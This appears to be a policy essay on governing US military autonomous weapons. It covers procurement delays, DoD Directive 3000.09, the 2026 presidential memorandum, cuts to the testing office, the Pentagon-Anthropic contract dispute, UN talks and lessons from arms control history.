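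Testing and production would be harder to speed up. Steckler argues that human evaluators limit the pace of testing as much as the technology does, and the Pentagon has been cutting its evaluators. The MQ-25's delays came from wiring tests, the approval of parts and a strike, and better design software would have fixed few of those. Some components that American drone makers need, such as batteries, rare earth minerals and older computer chips, come mostly from China or may soon do so. AI could help find substitutes, but someone would still have to build the mines and plants.

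AI would speed up existing factories before it could build many new ones, so its effect on a race may depend on which country already has the factories. If the United States and China had equally capable AI, the country with more drone production would turn it into weapons sooner. China produces more small drones, but the United States has production lines running today for stealth fighters and the jet drones that fly with them, partly because it kept buying crewed aircraft.

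## What slow fielding means for governing military AI

Slow fielding gives a government time to decide how soldiers may use drones. A large aircraft or ship reaches the force only after a few big decisions, and the public can usually find out who made them. Officials can attach conditions to each decision. For example, they could require that an operator be able to call off a drone's attack, or that the drone store the data behind its choice of target. If fielding took months instead of years, officials would have fewer chances to set such conditions and less time to do it.

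### Four decisions where officials can set conditions

Military leaders can limit what a weapon does when they write its requirements. In 2012, senior officers used this power to make the Navy's UCLASS carrier drone mainly a surveillance aircraft. Their motive was probably cost, but a requirement could also rule out attacks that no operator has approved. Since the Pentagon abolished the old requirements process in 2025, each service has set more of its own limits.

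Congress can refuse to pay for one use of a weapon without banning the weapon. In September 1985 an Air Force F-15 launched a missile that destroyed an American satellite in a test. Congress then barred spending on further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union did not resume its own tests. The Air Force canceled the missile program in 1988.

The Pentagon's testing office reports on major weapons before they enter full-rate production. It cannot cancel a program, but bad results can persuade officials with that authority to do so. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the Sergeant York, an antiaircraft gun with automatic target tracking, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion on it and realistic tests had gone badly.

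The Defense Department's acquisition chief approves full-rate production of the largest programs. The F-35 received that approval in March 2024, more than four years late, because pilots had not finished a required set of simulated battles. By then Lockheed Martin had built nearly 1,000 of the jets under smaller yearly orders, and several countries' air forces depended on them. A condition on approval has much less force at that stage than before the factory opened.

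The Air Force still has an early decision to make about its loyal wingmen, the choice of a main software supplier by summer 2027. If it wrote an abort command and a targeting record into the software standard it owns, every supplier would have to provide them, even for drones not yet designed.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter issued it in 2012 as deputy defense secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and Kathleen Hicks approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It also covers autonomous functions on crewed armed platforms.

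DoD Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires that the people who use a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever it uses force. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. Steckler calls the policy loose by design because it leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open to argument.

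Outsiders also cannot see the reviews, so they cannot tell whether one has ever stopped or changed a weapon. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, Congress requires the secretary to report waivers, but those reports do not show how strict the ordinary reviews are.

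In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version by early December. Yearly reviews could keep the rules in step with the technology, which did not happen in the ten years between the first two versions. They also give each administration a yearly chance to loosen the rules without asking Congress.

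A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of a rapid rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks to American troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense policy act would put much of the directive into law. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it chose its targets, and the department would have to log failures and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from choosing nuclear targets.

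The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the committee was not trying to slow the military down. The House committee's version gives fewer specifics and leaves more to the Pentagon. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, considers the defense policy act one of Congress's strongest tools for governing AI. Congress passes the act every year, so it can set rules without waiting for a particular drone to reach its next production decision.

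### Cuts to the testing office

Testing rules depend on people to carry out the tests. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its testing office to cut nearly 74 percent of its staff and 80 percent of its budget, according to Steckler. He cites two former directors of testing who warned that troops could end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most." The 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, yet the Senate draft would make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts.

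Trump's June memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy," but it also calls for standard methods of testing AI within 120 days and for a new test range. Both could improve testing, but they will not make up for the lost testers unless the Pentagon also hires people to use them.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using, refused contract changes that would have removed its limits on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance inside the United States. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) traces the standoff to reports that the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

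The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Liang calls the Pentagon's measures in February and March unprecedented coercion. The company and the department then fought in court. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in the online law journal *Just Security*, that vocabulary is part of the trouble. Tan wants the definitions updated because people do not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

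Both sides had serious arguments. A military cannot plan an operation around software that its supplier might withhold halfway through, and voters did not elect Anthropic to decide which lawful orders soldiers may follow. But few laws specifically address autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" permits a great deal, and a company that knows how its model fails may be the first to see that a use is unsafe.

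The June memorandum settled the matter in the government's favor, as far as contracts can. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or change it significantly without approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though exceptions of up to a year are allowed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that this leaves accountability with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators.

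The loss of suppliers' terms of use as a check on military AI matters for the argument about delay because they were one of the few checks that did not depend on slow procurement. The terms apply every time someone uses the software, so they can keep up with a tool that changes monthly.

### The UN talks

No treaty in force in late 2026 specifically limits autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, and in September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia did not join them, and Britain and NATO each use their own wording.

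The expert group's mandate called for it to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The conference works by consensus, so the United States or Russia alone can block a binding agreement. A new protocol takes effect only six months after the twentieth country accepts it. National decisions about money, testing and production will therefore govern the autonomous weapons that enter service in the next year or two.

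### What gets around these decisions

The argument that delay gives governments leverage depends on weapons being few, expensive and slow to build. Ukraine has been approving more than two new types of drone a day in 2026, too many for three senior officials to review carefully. The US Army wants to make or buy millions of drones within two or three years, and Hegseth is shortening approvals for weapons that shoot drones down, as *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November.

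Cheap drones escape review mainly because of their numbers, and most still need a pilot, so the directive's reviews matter less for them. Software is a harder problem because an update can give a weapon more independence after it has passed every review, and nobody outside the unit may notice. The Pentagon is also speeding up software development. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported that new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8.

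CSIS argues that governments should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon in its own right. Under the current definition, a program like Maven is probably exempt from the directive's reviews because a person still approves each strike. But Maven helps produce thousands of targets, so its errors could affect more people than any single drone's errors.

Military software has one slow checkpoint, the security authorization, which is meant to keep out hackers. It does not test whether the software can tell a school from a barracks. Officials could add such a test to the process while shortening the wait, because the accuracy test and the security paperwork serve different purposes.

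### Fear of falling behind

Governments that worry about losing a race may remove safeguards along with delays. The June memorandum accuses rivals of using autonomous weapons "with little regard for appropriate human oversight," and some American military leaders have said the United States may have to build such weapons if its competitors do. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has also cut back its work assessing the risk of harm to civilians, and that technology and government leaders still insist the military is moving too slowly.

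*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes the memorandum as paying "lip service" to rights and the law. That judgment is somewhat harsh, because the memorandum requires AI systems that people can monitor and correct, and makes commanders answerable for their use. The stronger criticism is that the administration has kept the requirements while cutting the staff who would check compliance, which can end a safeguard without repealing it.

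Legacy platforms slow the arrival of new aircraft because they absorb money and attention. The delay gives officials time to write rules, but it does not ensure that they will. The Air Force expanded its Predator patrols slowly between 2001 and 2007, yet the Pentagon had no directive on autonomous weapons until 2012.

### The people who will defend autonomous weapons

Governments may find it easier to set rules for autonomous systems now, before the Pentagon has bought them in quantity. After that, a rule that would ground a drone or force a redesign will threaten factories and careers, and the systems will have the kind of political support that now protects the A-10 and the Littoral Combat Ship. Congress has already kept the uncrewed Global Hawk flying against the Air Force's wishes.

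Autonomous systems are quickly gaining supporters. Venture capitalists put nearly $50 billion into defense technology in 2025, up from $7 billion a decade ago, according to Steckler. Toh and Ayoub find that Palantir and Anduril have increased their share of defense revenue faster than most comparable contractors, and that industry leaders increasingly help shape policy on buying, testing and overseeing the technology they sell. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, told Steckler that the new companies may try to "buy their competition or destroy them in the halls of the White House."

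Careers in autonomous warfare are following the funding. In July 2026 Hegseth created the post of manager for uncrewed systems, who reports directly to the department's leaders (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in peacetime, and cited an acquisition system that could not keep up with technology (Oliverio 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Each service will add its own command beneath it (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months after the announcement, the new command's planners received deadlines for setting it up, according to an internal memo (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

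These commands would give drone officers the path to senior rank that Predator pilots lacked, and should weaken resistance from crewed aviation. They would also create generals whose budgets depend on autonomous weapons. But a single command might make governing easier in one respect, because Congress could question one commander about training, accidents and rules of use. The Senate committee's draft calls for a similar command and would make it responsible for doctrine.

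### Weapons that governments limited early and late

Arms control history only partly supports the case for acting early. In 1899, before any country had an air force, governments at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Several major powers refused to renew the ban in 1907, and an Italian pilot dropped bombs in Libya four years later. Governments had little invested in aerial bombing when they banned it, but the ban failed once aircraft became useful.

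The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy had already invested enormous sums in battleships when they agreed, in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, to limit them and to stop building new ones for ten years, with a few exceptions. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, and Japan 315,000. The Americans scrapped ships that were still under construction and turned two unfinished battle cruisers into aircraft carriers. The expense of battleships helped the negotiators because every government wanted to spend less. Battleships were also few and impossible to hide, so cheating was difficult.

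The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies competed to build them until a second treaty restricted them in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later. A treaty today that capped only large combat drones could push countries toward small ones, as the 1922 treaty pushed navies toward cruisers.

The ban on blinding lasers is the strongest example in favor of early rules. In October 1995 governments banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, under the same UN convention under which talks on autonomous weapons are now held. The United States canceled a laser of this kind that month, and no army yet relied on one. The ban has largely held, but it was narrow, leaving armies free to use laser rangefinders, and few of them badly wanted the weapon they gave up.

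Missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, are a closer match for military AI. A satellite can count launchers but cannot see how many warheads are inside a missile, just as it cannot see whether a drone's software waits for a pilot's permission to fire. The United States first fielded these missiles in 1970. Two years later it signed an agreement with the Soviet Union that capped missile launchers but not warheads, partly because the Americans were ahead. The Soviet Union soon caught up, and Henry Kissinger, who had led the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

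The size of the investment therefore seems to matter less than whether a weapon is useful and whether rivals can verify each other's compliance with limits. Autonomy is useful and hard to verify, so an international ban is unlikely soon. That is a reason to write national rules while the software is still in competition. Rules that also make the weapon more reliable need not depend on a rival's good behavior.

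### Which delays to keep

Steckler would remove many barriers to military AI, but he would modernize testing and oversight rather than eliminate them. He would let soldiers test cheap, simple drones in the field and save careful evaluation for complex weapons. Specialists should try to fool those weapons' sensors and corrupt their training data, as an enemy would. He also wants minimum standards for technical maturity and for working with other systems.

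His historical examples suggest that skipping these steps can cause delays as well as deaths. The Army contracted for the THAAD missile defense system in 1992, and the system failed repeatedly in tests from 1995. Lockheed told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame, and the first system did not reach troops until 2008. In Vietnam, marines went into combat with early M-16 rifles that often jammed. Soldiers may also leave a weapon unused if they distrust it, so adoption depends partly on testing.

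Others see each delay as a risk to deterrence, the ability to discourage an attack by convincing an enemy that its losses would be too great. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, says the West has already lost deterrence against China because of excessive regulation and bureaucracy. Hegseth has called the buying of new weapons "unacceptably slow." Sankar's company profits from faster buying, but the reasoning does not depend on his motives. China's leaders would decide whether to invade Taiwan partly by considering what the United States had in the region on the first day, and a drone still in testing would do little to deter them. Steckler himself warns that a major war might leave no time to catch up.

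The disagreement is about whether a rushed weapon deters anyone. The Switchblade drones that Replicator bought had struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine, and Chinese planners can read about those problems. Delay probably strengthens deterrence when testing finds a fault that an enemy would exploit. Both camps would gladly cut the months an office spends circulating a memo, because that delay adds no safety.

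Human approval of each strike is the hardest safeguard to assess, because the harm from the delay depends on the mission. Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on every target that Maven's users can process at their peak of 5,000 a day. That would take about 417 hours of work, or 52 people on eight-hour shifts, which a department with a budget of $1 trillion can afford. But if a missile is seconds from a ship, a five-minute review would mean losing the ship, and Steckler accepts full autonomy for some defensive tasks of this kind. He adds that the line between defense and offense is often blurred, as when a Ukrainian unit attacks to push back an invader, and that someone must remain accountable in both cases.
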